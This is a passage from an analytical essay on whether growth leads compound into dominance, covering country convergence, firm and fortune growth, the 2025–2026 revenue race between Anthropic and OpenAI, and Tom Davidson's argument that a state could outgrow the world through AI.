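Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, found that income gaps between countries had begun to narrow after earlier widening. They compared countries' income per head with their growth over the following ten years. The gaps widened by 0.5 per cent a year from 1985 to 1995, but narrowed by 0.7 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015. The richest quarter of countries grew fastest in the 1980s but slowest afterwards, while growth in the other three quarters sped up.

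Such convergence would limit how far a fast grower could get ahead. A rate of 0.7 per cent means that a country's growth falls by 0.7 percentage points for each one-unit rise in its log income. A country with a lasting growth advantage of one point a year would stop widening its lead once its income per head was about four times that of an otherwise similar country. To become nine times as rich, it would need an advantage of about 1.5 points. At a rate of 2 per cent, which economists often find among countries with similar schooling, policies and institutions, a one-point advantage would make it only about 1.6 times as rich.

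The evidence for the reversal depends partly on how researchers treat lasting differences between countries. Acemoglu and Molina (2021), in *Comment on "Converging to Convergence"*, found no major change in patterns of convergence. They argue that a test should allow each country its own long-run level of income. Kremer and colleagues reply that doing so removes the differences that a study of catching up should explain. Their simpler measure is more relevant to dominance because it shows whether rich countries are pulling away, whatever the reason.

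Poorer countries can also catch up because richer ones slow down. Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, estimated the income that each country's investment, population and education would support. Countries above that level later grew more slowly. In his preferred calculation, this slowdown accounts for close to a third of measured convergence between 1960 and 2019. His clearest case is Japan, a rich country that grew slowly for decades after 1990. The estimate depends on how well a few variables capture the income an economy can sustain.

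Poorer countries may already have stopped catching up with richer ones. World Bank data described by the website Today in the Markets show almost no relationship between countries' incomes and their growth from 2015 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. But China has continued to gain on the United States, with its income per head rising from 29.2 per cent of the American level in 2021 to 33.5 per cent in 2026, according to Basis Point Insight's *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling*.

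### Growth and size among firms

Gibrat's law holds that a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size, so a lead does not affect how fast a firm grows. Bronwyn Hall (1987), in *The Relationship Between Firm Size and Firm Growth in the US Manufacturing Sector*, found that the law held for the larger listed firms but that the smaller ones grew somewhat faster.

*Who Creates Jobs?* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2013) studied nearly all private employers in the United States and found that small firms grew faster mainly because many of them were young. Among firms of the same age, size had no systematic effect on growth. Young firms also failed more often, so the average growth of the survivors was high partly because slow growers had closed.

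Gibrat's law implies that volatility does not depend on size either, but it clearly does. Stanley, Amaral and colleagues (1996), in *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies*, examined all listed American manufacturers from 1975 to 1991. They found that the standard deviation of yearly growth fell slowly with size, roughly as sales to the power −0.15. A firm with ten times the sales of another is therefore about 30 per cent less volatile, whereas it would be 68 per cent less volatile if it were a collection of ten independent firms of the smaller size. The parts of a company evidently tend to do well or badly together, because they share managers, customers and a reputation.

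Chance variation from small numbers would average out much faster as companies grow, so it cannot account for most of the volatility of big companies. Very large gains and losses were also more common than a bell curve would predict.

Volatility falls slowly with firm size, which still favours large firms a little. Noise lowers the typical growth of a firm with 30 per cent volatility by 4.5 percentage points a year, compared with about 2.3 points for a firm ten times as large. If both had the same expected growth, the larger firm would have the higher typical growth rate.

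### How rarely companies keep growing fast

Louis Chan, Jason Karceski and Josef Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, tested whether American companies that grew fast kept growing fast. By chance alone, one company in 32 should grow faster than the median for five years in a row. Fast sales growth persisted somewhat more than that, but long-run earnings growth persisted no more than expected by chance. Analysts' forecasts were too optimistic and helped little in identifying the companies that would grow fastest.

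The difference between sales and earnings fits the idea that success attracts competitors. A company's sales can keep growing while new rivals force it to lower prices or spend more on advertising. Because earnings pay for much of a company's growth, a lead in sales alone may not compound for long.

A few companies have nonetheless produced most of the gains on the stock market. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), Hendrik Bessembinder measured how much more wealth about 25,300 American companies created for shareholders from 1926 to 2016 than the same money would have earned in short-term government debt. The best-performing 4 per cent accounted for the whole net gain of about 35 trillion dollars, and 90 companies accounted for half of it. More than half of all stocks did worse than government debt over their lifetimes.

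The gains were extremely concentrated, but no single company came close to dominating. The most successful, ExxonMobil, produced less than 3 per cent of the net gain. Such concentration does not require lasting differences in growth, since luck alone produces it in the models with equal growth rates.

An investment can also compound quickly while the company itself does not. In later work, Bessembinder found that the best-performing American stock from the end of 1925 to the end of 2023 was the tobacco company Altria. With every dividend reinvested, one dollar grew to about 2.65 million, or 16.3 per cent a year. Altria did not come to own the economy, because it paid out much of its profit and most of its shareholders spent the money or invested it elsewhere. To keep all of that growth, a company must be able to reinvest its profits in something as profitable as its existing business.

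The largest American companies, as a group, have steadily increased their share of corporate assets. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann used tax statistics for all American corporations and found that the largest 1 per cent held about 70 per cent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 per cent in the 2010s. The share held by the largest 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent. Concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and those industries also grew faster. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann conclude that economies of scale have become stronger.

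The largest 0.1 per cent of US corporations, however, grew from about 500 companies in the early 1930s, when the country had roughly half a million corporations, to about 6,000 in the 2010s, when it had nearly six million. The group's members also changed. Its share can rise even while its members compete intensely, much as the strongest yeast mutations took over together before any one lineage did.

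A single firm has occasionally reached the 90 per cent threshold within its industry. Standard Oil refined about 90 per cent of American oil around 1880, partly because it had bought its rivals. New oil fields and competitors had reduced its share to about two-thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up.

### Private fortunes

Differences in how fast wealth can grow persist more between people than between countries. In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) studied twelve years of tax records for the whole population of Norway. People's average yearly returns on net worth had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Those at the 90th percentile of the wealth distribution earned about 18 points more than those at the 10th.

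Part of that gap reflects debt, because interest payments sharply reduce returns for people with little net worth. But returns differed even within the same type of asset, and the same people tended to earn high returns year after year. Fagereng and colleagues attribute this persistence partly to stable choices about risk and partly to financial knowledge and business skill. Children's returns also resembled their parents'.

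Lasting growth gaps like these should lead to dominance. Taxes reduced the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles from 18 points to 10. Spending slows the growth of wealth further, and twelve years is too short to show whether an investor's advantage would last a lifetime.

The largest fortunes have not kept their places for long. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) tracks the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans. Only 34 of the people on the first list, in 1982, were still among the 400 in 2014. Many had died and left their money to several heirs or to charity. Others had fortunes that grew more slowly than those of newcomers. The rich as a group did not necessarily lose ground, since one very rich person usually replaced another.

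Unlike a country or company, a fortune divides into several smaller actors when its owner dies, unless a single heir or trust takes over. An equal split among three heirs every 30 years lowers the growth of each line of inheritance by an average of 3.7 percentage points a year.

### Two pairs in the formulas

Countries' growth looks much more volatile in data by decade than in yearly figures. Easterly and colleagues report that growth rates over a decade had a standard deviation of more than 2.5 percentage points across countries. If a third of that variance reflects lasting differences and the rest is luck, the luck corresponds to proportional shocks of about 6.5 per cent a year. The standard error of Pritchett and Summers's twenty-year forecast corresponds to shocks of about 7 per cent a year. By contrast, yearly growth in both China and the United States has varied by only about 2 points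 since 2017, mostly because of the pandemic. Yearly figures miss most of the long-run noise because good and bad periods last for many years.

At market exchange rates, China's output is about 65 per cent of America's. In the latest forecasts for 2026 and 2027, China grows about 2 percentage points a year faster. The table shows what would happen if China kept that lead, or half of it, permanently.

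The second pair is Amazon and Walmart. According to the companies' annual reports, Amazon's sales rose from 89 billion dollars in 2014 to 638 billion in 2024. Walmart's rose from 486 to 681 billion in about the same period. On the log scale, Amazon's sales grew 16 points a year faster.

If lasting growth rates among large companies have a standard deviation of 5 points and volatility is 20 per cent, the shrinkage formula implies that an observer with ten years of data should expect a fraction of 0.38 of that lead to last. The expected lasting lead is about 6 points, with roughly a one-in-eight chance that Walmart has the higher lasting rate. The actual gap in 2024 was a little over 5 points. The standard deviation and volatility are illustrative assumptions, and the fraction would be smaller if lasting differences are rarer, as the evidence on earnings suggests.

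| Pair | Permanent growth gap | Volatility of each | Years until the faster one leads | Years until it holds 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | 2 points | 2 per cent | 35 | 160 |
| China and the United States | 2 points | 6.5 per cent | 95 | 250 |
| China and the United States | 1 point | 6.5 per cent | 310 | 650 |
| Amazon and Walmart | 6 points | 8 and 2.5 per cent | 7 | 54 |
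| Amazon and Walmart | 6 points | 20 per cent | 62 | 124 |

*Dates at which the chance reaches 95 per cent, with independent shocks. China starts at 65 per cent of American output at market exchange rates, and Amazon at 94 per cent of Walmart's sales. The last column refers to the pair's combined total.*

The fourth row uses the volatility of each company's yearly sales growth from 2015 to 2024. These volatilities are probably too low for a long forecast, for the same reason that the yearly figures for countries are.

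Even the slowest times in the table assume a permanent gap in growth rates, but gaps between countries have usually faded. If a lead of 2 percentage points a year over one decade fades in line with the average correlations, it falls to about 0.65 points in the next decade, 0.4 in the one after and 0.13 in the third. Over those three decades China's output would gain about 12 per cent on America's, rising from 65 to about 73 per cent of it, and then stop gaining. This estimate leaves out population change and any further catch-up growth from China being poorer, which would now add about 0.8 points a year at the 2005–15 rate.

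### Missing cases and a single history

Historical samples tend to include too many winners. Pritchett and Summers mention the economist Bradford De Long's criticism of studies that follow today's rich countries back in time. These countries seem to have grown steadily because only the ones that did are rich today. In 1890, Argentina's income per head was about the same as France's or Germany's, so someone choosing future leaders then might well have included it. The Amazon and Walmart example has the same defect, since few people would choose a pair in which the fast-growing company had failed in its third year.

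Researchers also drop cases because the data are poor or unusual. Pritchett and Summers left out the successor states of the Soviet Union, which had fewer than 25 years of data. In some tests, they also left out five countries where war had disrupted growth, including Iraq and Liberia. These choices are reasonable for estimating China's growth in normal times, but for a forecast over centuries, they remove some of the events most likely to end a lead.

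If yearly growth has a volatility of 6.5 per cent, it would take about 230 years of data to tell with 95 per cent accuracy which of two countries has a growth rate one percentage point higher, but reliable yearly output figures for most countries begin after 1950.

An actor's boundaries can also change. In 1870, Britain alone produced 9 per cent of world output. Adding India, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, all then under British rule, raises the figure to about 23 per cent. Britain gained most of this addition through conquest and settlement and lost it when the colonies became independent, so neither change is good evidence of how fast Britain itself grew.

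Wars, break-ups and taxes affect the measured growth rates too. Two world wars held back much of Europe and Asia while the American share rose to its peak in 1950. A forecast that uses past volatility therefore assumes that such events will be about as common and severe as before. That may be wrong for an actor close to dominance, whose rivals have more reason to tax it, break it up or fight it. The historical record does not show how strongly those rivals would respond, because no country in Maddison's table ever produced more than a third of world output.

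## The record of AI developers since 2023

AI developers grow so fast that one can check the log-ratio formula's predictions within a year or two. The best-documented pair is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, Anthropic's revenue rose from 41 million dollars in 2023 to 386 million in 2024 and 4.59 billion in 2025. More recent comparisons mostly use the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

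### When Anthropic would overtake OpenAI

OpenAI's run rate rose from about 6 billion dollars at the end of 2024 to just over 20 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from about 1 billion to about 9 billion. If both had kept growing at these rates, the date of the crossing would follow in three steps:

1. On the log scale, OpenAI grew by log(20/6), or 1.2, and Anthropic by log 9, or 2.2. The growth gap Δ was therefore about 1 log unit a year.
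2. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was still 2.2 times as large, a lead of 0.8 log units.
3. At 1 log unit a year, Anthropic needs about 0.8 years to close that lead. It draws level in October 2026, when both have run rates of about 53 billion dollars.

The crossing date is sensitive to the starting figures. Financial Express also cites OpenAI's statement that it was earning 1 billion dollars a quarter at the end of 2024, or 4 billion a year. With 4 billion in place of 6, the growth gap falls to 0.6 and the crossing moves to May 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected a date between the two estimates. In a December 2025 interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's within a year was perhaps the most likely outcome.

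Anthropic overtook OpenAI much sooner. The second quarter of 2026 was the first in which it earned more than OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue (billion dollars) | OpenAI's revenue (billion dollars) | Anthropic's revenue divided by OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
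| Second | 11.6 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Third | 17.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 |

*Anthropic's figures come from its filings for a share sale, the first by subtraction. OpenAI's come from press reports.*

Interpolating between the first two quarters puts the date when Anthropic's run rate passed OpenAI's in early March, about seven months earlier than forecast. Almost all of the error came from Anthropic growing faster than it had in 2025. At their 2025 growth rates, OpenAI would have reached a run rate of 49 billion dollars at the end of September and Anthropic 47 billion. OpenAI reported close to 50 billion, while Anthropic reached about 71 billion.

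### Who reported the figures

Anthropic's recent figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to publish accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Run rate (billion dollars) | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic | over 47 | the company |
| End of July | Anthropic | over 65 | unnamed sources |
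| Mid-August | OpenAI | over 40 | press reports |
| End of September | Anthropic | about 71 | derived from the company's filing |
| End of September | OpenAI | nearly 70 | unnamed sources |
| End of September | OpenAI | nearly 50 | the company's finance chief |
| End of October | Anthropic | about 81 | the company's filing |
| End of November | OpenAI | about 50 | unnamed sources |

The May figure comes from an announcement reported in Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, takes the October figure from Anthropic's filing and calculates the September figure. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the November figure for OpenAI and the finance chief's confirmation of the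 lower September figure.

OpenAI has two run-rate figures for September because it and Anthropic count some sales differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays 100 dollars for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full 100 dollars as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The 70 billion dollar figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's run rate using Anthropic's method.

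One can instead restate Anthropic's revenue by OpenAI's method. According to Reuters, Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16 per cent of what it earns through them, and such sales made up half of its revenue in 2025. If that share still holds, the deduction is about 8 per cent of revenue, which lowers the September run rate from 71 to 65 billion dollars. Anthropic then leads by about 30 per cent, but by only 1 per cent if both companies count the full price customers pay. The results differ because cloud partners apparently keep a far larger part of what customers pay for OpenAI's models than of what they pay for Anthropic's. The lower figures are more useful for forecasting growth, since a company can reinvest only the money it receives. Counting Anthropic's revenue this way delays the March crossing by only about ten days.

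It is less clear what the August figure for OpenAI includes. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* cites a Financial Times report that it also included partners' sales, but OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of 10 billion dollars already corresponds to 40 billion a year without them. Treating the reported 40 and 70 billion as one series would imply that OpenAI grew by 75 per cent in six weeks.

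Run rates also exaggerate short-term changes. Ehsan explains that Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. Usage fees make up 79 per cent of its revenue, so one busy or quiet month can change the run rate considerably.

### A growth gap that keeps changing

Between the first and second quarters of 2026, Anthropic gained 0.73 log units on OpenAI, most of the gain that the 2025 trend implied for a whole year. Between the second and third quarters it gained nothing, because both companies grew by almost half. In October Anthropic's run rate rose by 14 per cent, while OpenAI's did not change.

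After the third quarter, investors cut their forecasts of Anthropic's year-end run rate to about 74 billion dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Anthropic had passed that figure by the end of October. OpenAI expected its run rate to reach 70 billion dollars, by its own count, at the end of the year, but with a month left it was still about 50 billion.

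Model releases explain some of these changes. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled after a weak reception for GPT-6.2. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to models that users disliked, and expects a better model to revive its growth. On this account, a good release acts like a shock to a developer's growth rate that fades once a rival releases something better.

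### Computing capacity

Developers need computing capacity both to train models and to serve customers. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. In each of those years, OpenAI's revenue run rate was about 10 billion dollars per gigawatt. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) estimates that Anthropic had 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026, which would make the two companies nearly equal in capacity. The estimate is rough because it is based on announced deals.

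The same firm expects Anthropic to have more than 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Its capacity would then grow by 0.5 to 0.7 log units a year, whereas its revenue run rate grew by 2.2 in 2025. Unless Anthropic earns much more from each gigawatt, its revenue cannot keep growing as fast as it did that year. PYMNTS reports a revenue target of 190 to 200 billion dollars for 2028, which also implies growth of only about 0.5 log units a year from October's run rate.

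Planned spending shows no clear leader either. Parekh's newsletter comparison in *AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at 895 billion dollars and OpenAI's at 750 billion, but these sums cover different periods. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, Anthropic expects to spend only about 452 billion of a slightly later total of 901 billion before the end of 2030. Some of the rest falls as late as 2045. OpenAI's 750 billion runs only to the end of the decade, so OpenAI has committed about two-thirds more over those years, which matter most for the current contest.

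### The lead in capability

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests of AI models into a single index. The top model on the index changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. If some of these changes were a developer replacing its own model, the lead passed between companies fewer than 17 times.

Which company leads therefore depends on whether the measure is revenue, computing capacity or capability. Anthropic has led OpenAI in revenue since the spring of 2026, but OpenAI has larger spending commitments up to 2030, and Parekh gives the two companies' best models the same capability score, 174. In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argues that the number of tokens (pieces of text) a company's models process matters more than revenue, and that OpenAI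 is gaining share of tokens because it charges less for them. He has an interest in that conclusion, but price cuts can lower revenue even when usage grows.

A model in which shocks to growth rates fade would produce frequent changes at the top. Such changes are also compatible with a lasting advantage that is small compared with the effect of each release. Seventeen changes among several companies aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

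### Shocks to one developer and shocks to all

Several shocks in 2026 each hit a single developer. OpenAI paused some of its training over safety concerns and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei said that Anthropic would start training its next model in January, at least six weeks late, to strengthen security and alignment, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*. If a developer's revenue stopped growing for six weeks while a rival's continued to rise by 1.5 log units a year, its revenue would fall by about 16 per cent relative to the rival's. The actual loss from such a delay is probably smaller, because customers keep buying the existing models.

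Other shocks hit all developers, though seldom equally. A chip shortage raises costs for everyone, but most for developers with too little capacity under long-term contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter, which helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. An electricity shortage would do less harm to a developer with its own supply. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators.

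Bad news about one developer can also become a shock to the whole industry. Share prices fell after the report of OpenAI's flat revenue, and those of SoftBank, one of its investors, fell by as much as 10 per cent, according to Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. If investors conclude that AI earns less than they had hoped, every developer finds it harder to raise money, and those that spend more than they earn suffer most.

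Regulation could be a shock to one developer or to all of them. In September, Amodei called for developers to slow down, but on Zvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will not slow its progress unless the whole industry does. A developer that pauses alone loses ground, but relative sizes stay the same if everyone pauses. If a rule halved every developer's growth rate, the fastest would take twice as long to reach any given share.

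### Why followers stay close

Followers can copy some of what leaders discover. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the most capable models. If the delay stays constant, the ratio between leader and follower does too, at any steady rate of exponential growth. For example, if some useful ability triples every year, a developer three months behind always has about three-quarters as much of it as the leader. Test results may overstate the ability of open-weight models, though, if their developers prepare them for well-known tests.

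Some followers learn from the leader by training their own models on its models' answers. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* considers it likely that these include rival laboratories. Anthropic's revenue was 33 billion dollars in nine months, so the customers who broke its terms accounted for about 1.7 to 2.3 billion. Unlike most companies that are copied, Anthropic was paid for at least part of the copying, but what its rivals learned may be worth more than the fees.

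Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that followers would catch up even without copying, because additional computing power improves models less and less. A common approximation for a language model's error at predicting text is

*L* = *L*₀ + *aC*^(−α),

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *L*₀ is the error that no amount of computing power can remove, and *a* and α are positive constants. If the leader uses *r* times as much computing power as a follower, its error is lower by

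*aC*^(−α) × (1 − *r*^(−α)),

where *C* is now the follower's computing power. The second factor is always below 1. The leader's advantage therefore never exceeds *aC*^(−α), the error that the follower has yet to remove. That quantity shrinks towards zero as the follower's computing power grows, even if the leader's grows much faster.

If α is 0.15 and the leader uses ten times as much computing power as the follower, the leader's removable error is 29 per cent lower. After both increase their computing power a thousandfold, the gap between their errors is about a third as large.

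A smaller difference in error does not always mean a smaller difference in usefulness. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that fails at 1 per cent of steps completes 37 per cent of tasks, while one that fails at 2 per cent completes only 13 per cent. When both error rates fall tenfold, the success rates rise to 90 and 82 per cent, so the follower catches up on a fixed task. But customers may move on to longer tasks, where the difference is large again. They may also all choose the better of two similar models. The formula also holds the training method fixed, but a developer with more computing power can run more experiments and may find a better method first.

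### AI that improves AI

A leader could pull away if its models sped up its own research, because each improvement would speed up the next and the developer's growth rate would rise with its size. Zvi calls this "closing the loop" and reads it as the core of Anthropic's business plan. He also reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. Davidson, in an appendix to Forethought's analysis of states, considers whether a single company could outgrow the world this way.

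According to Mint, Anthropic reported that its models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The figures come from a document meant to sell shares.

The amount of code written is also a poor measure of research speed. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI reduces that time to zero, the researcher works only twice as fast. Experiments still need chips, and someone has to choose which experiments to run. Anthropic's revenue per employee, another imperfect measure, rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. This increase is much smaller than the increase in code, and growing demand for AI explains some of it.

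People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had experienced programmers do 246 real tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. The programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust reports of faster work that are based on impressions.

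Revenue has not yet shown the pattern expected from strong feedback. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 0.84 log units in the first quarter of 2026, 0.89 in the second and 0.38 in the third. If the growth rate had risen with even the fifth root of size, it would have increased by about 40 per cent over this period instead of falling by more than half. But research takes time to reach customers, and competition or scarce computing capacity can hide its effects on revenue, so this test could easily miss real feedback.

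Even if AI models speed up AI research, this does not necessarily favour the leader. If every developer's models speed up its research equally, the developers' relative positions change faster but still depend on who was growing faster before. Anthropic also sells its best programming tools to the public, including people who work for its competitors. The leader gains an extra advantage from this feedback only if it keeps its best models to itself, or if a small difference between models makes a large difference to research.

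### What two years of data can support

Anthropic's run rate rose from a sixth of OpenAI's at the end of 2024 to 1.6 times OpenAI's at the end of October 2026. The measured growth gap over these 22 months is 1.24 log units a year. To estimate how much of that gap will last, we need to know how volatile each company's growth is and how much lasting growth rates differ among AI developers.

The swings in growth during 2026 allow a rough estimate of volatility. OpenAI grew at yearly rates of about 0.65 log units in the spring, 1.6 in the summer and zero in October and November, a standard deviation of 0.8. If spells of fast or slow growth last about as long as the typical lead on Epoch's index, τ is seven weeks, and the earlier formula for fading growth-rate shocks, 2*d*²τ, gives a volatility of about 40 per cent for OpenAI and 60 per cent for Anthropic. Each estimate uses only three observations,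 so the true values could be very different. Longer spells would raise both estimates.

Nobody knows the spread of lasting rates, so the table uses two values.

| Spread of lasting rates; volatility | Fraction of the gap expected to last | Expected lasting gap (log units a year) | Chance that OpenAI has the higher lasting rate | Years until Anthropic holds 90 per cent of the pair's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
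| 20 points; 50 per cent | 0.23 | 0.28 | 13% | 6 |
| 20 points; 70 per cent | 0.13 | 0.16 | 27% | 11 |
| 50 points; 50 per cent | 0.65 | 0.80 | 3% | 2 |
| 50 points; 70 per cent | 0.48 | 0.60 | 12% | 3 |

*The last column starts from run rates of 81 and 50 billion dollars and leaves out further noise.*

The data therefore suggest that Anthropic is the faster-growing of the two, but it would need anywhere from two to eleven years to dominate, depending on a number that nobody has measured. The calculation also assumes that each developer has a lasting growth rate. If those rates change permanently, as they did in the yeast experiments with each new mutation, even the two-year forecast may be useless.

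Forecasts for a single company are hardly more certain. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found that Anthropic's filed accounts are consistent with revenue next year of about $82 billion if the recent slowdown continues, or $193 billion at the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the same accounts.

If the pair kept growing at their 2025 rates, Anthropic would hold 90 per cent of their combined revenue around the start of 2029. Its run rate would then be 6.8 trillion dollars, almost 6 per cent of last year's world output, so limits to growth would probably slow it before that point. Even with 90 per cent of the pair's revenue, Anthropic would have a much smaller share of the industry, which also includes Google and many Chinese developers.

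### Why revenue is not power

Anthropic's revenue run rate of 81 billion dollars is about an eighth of Walmart's yearly sales, and few people worry that Walmart will become dominant. Anthropic also isn't free to use much of that revenue, because it goes to the companies that supply its computing capacity. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned 1.70 dollars in the third quarter for every dollar it spent on computing.

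Those suppliers have power over Anthropic. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needs. Google and Amazon also own large stakes in Anthropic, so they profit from its growth even when it takes customers from them. If Anthropic came to dominate AI, much of the resulting wealth would belong to its rivals.

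Anthropic also separates control from ownership. According to its *S-1*, the registration statement for its share sale, the seven founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters through a single share with no claim on profits. A separate trust elects a majority of the directors. A forecast of Anthropic's revenue therefore does not show who would decide how to use its money and models.

A developer can also have power that earns it no revenue. Observer reports that Anthropic offers one version of its latest model, Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations for work in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Restricting access lowers sales but leaves the developer with an ability that others lack. A laboratory that kept its strongest model only for its own research might fall behind in revenue while moving ahead in capability, and outsiders who tracked only its revenue run rate would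 underestimate it.

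## Whether one state could outgrow the rest through AI

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position of an actor whose technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Military power is the obvious way to get one, but in a 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers whether a country could do so by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anybody or breaking international norms. He calls his answers speculative, and he leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

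### More than half of the world economy

Davidson's argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do all the work people do. An economy with AGI could use its output to build more chips and robots, which would produce still more output. Davidson therefore expects growth to become faster than exponential, though he notes that most economists do not expect a large acceleration. In his equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so the largest economy eventually produces more than 99 per cent of world output.

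Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so trade changes which economy is the largest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded with one another and not with the United States, their bloc would be three times as large and would grow three times as fast. A country or bloc must therefore produce more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce that much.

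Davidson thinks the United States could also produce more than half of world output on its own. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States already has a quarter of world output, so the comparison only works if the eightfold rise is in the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's. That ratio is now one-third, and eight times that would be 8 to 3, or a share of 73 per cent.

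But Britain's rise was slow. On Maddison's figures, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's grew only 1.8-fold between 1820 and 1870, so an eightfold rise must have taken far longer. A 1.8-fold increase in the same ratio would raise the United States' share of world output from 25 to 38 per cent.

Even a state with more than half of world output would need extraordinary growth to dominate. Suppose a leader with 60 per cent stops trading with the rest of the world, and each side's growth rate then rises in proportion to its own output. If the leader grows by 10 per cent a year at first, its share reaches 90 per cent after a little over nine years. By then its economy is 16 times its original size and doubling every five months. If growth ran into limits after the leader's output had quadrupled, its share would be only 75 per cent.

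### The price of leaving the world economy

A leader that stops trading also slows its own growth. In Davidson's equation, the leader grows by 10 per cent on its own but would grow by nearly 17 per cent as part of a single world economy.

No country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. The leading country would keep its share of world output, and he argues that it might accept the loss because an economy that doubles every year or every week would soon recover.

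Davidson's own equation implies a slower recovery at lower growth rates. When output falls to a third, so does the growth rate, and the time needed to regain the old output is 2 divided by the old growth rate. An economy that had been growing by 10 per cent a year would need 20 years, unless it could repair its supply chains sooner, while one that had been growing by 100 per cent a year would need two. Davidson considers gradual separation more plausible than a sudden break. The leader could also stay in the world economy and use the threat of leaving to demand better terms.

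One reply is that trade shares the gains from AI, so the leader's trading partners would grow too. Davidson himself provides much of the argument for this. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and AI is most valuable when combined with them. American AI might tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell such advice, German firms could keep most of the profit, and the German government could tax it. A firm such as ASML could also refuse a poor offer and wait for the second-best AI developer.

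The case is weaker if one company controls the best AI. It could charge monopoly prices and use the profits to buy its partners' factories. European colonial powers built mines and railways in other countries without making those countries their equals.

### How quickly others could copy

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his argument. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had developed. To prevent such copying, a government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad, keep out spies and hackers, and ensure that no rival obtained a new robot to take apart. Even an announcement can help rivals. Davidson thinks OpenAI made models like o1 much easier to build by publishing a graph showing that o1 did better when it used more computing power to answer a question.

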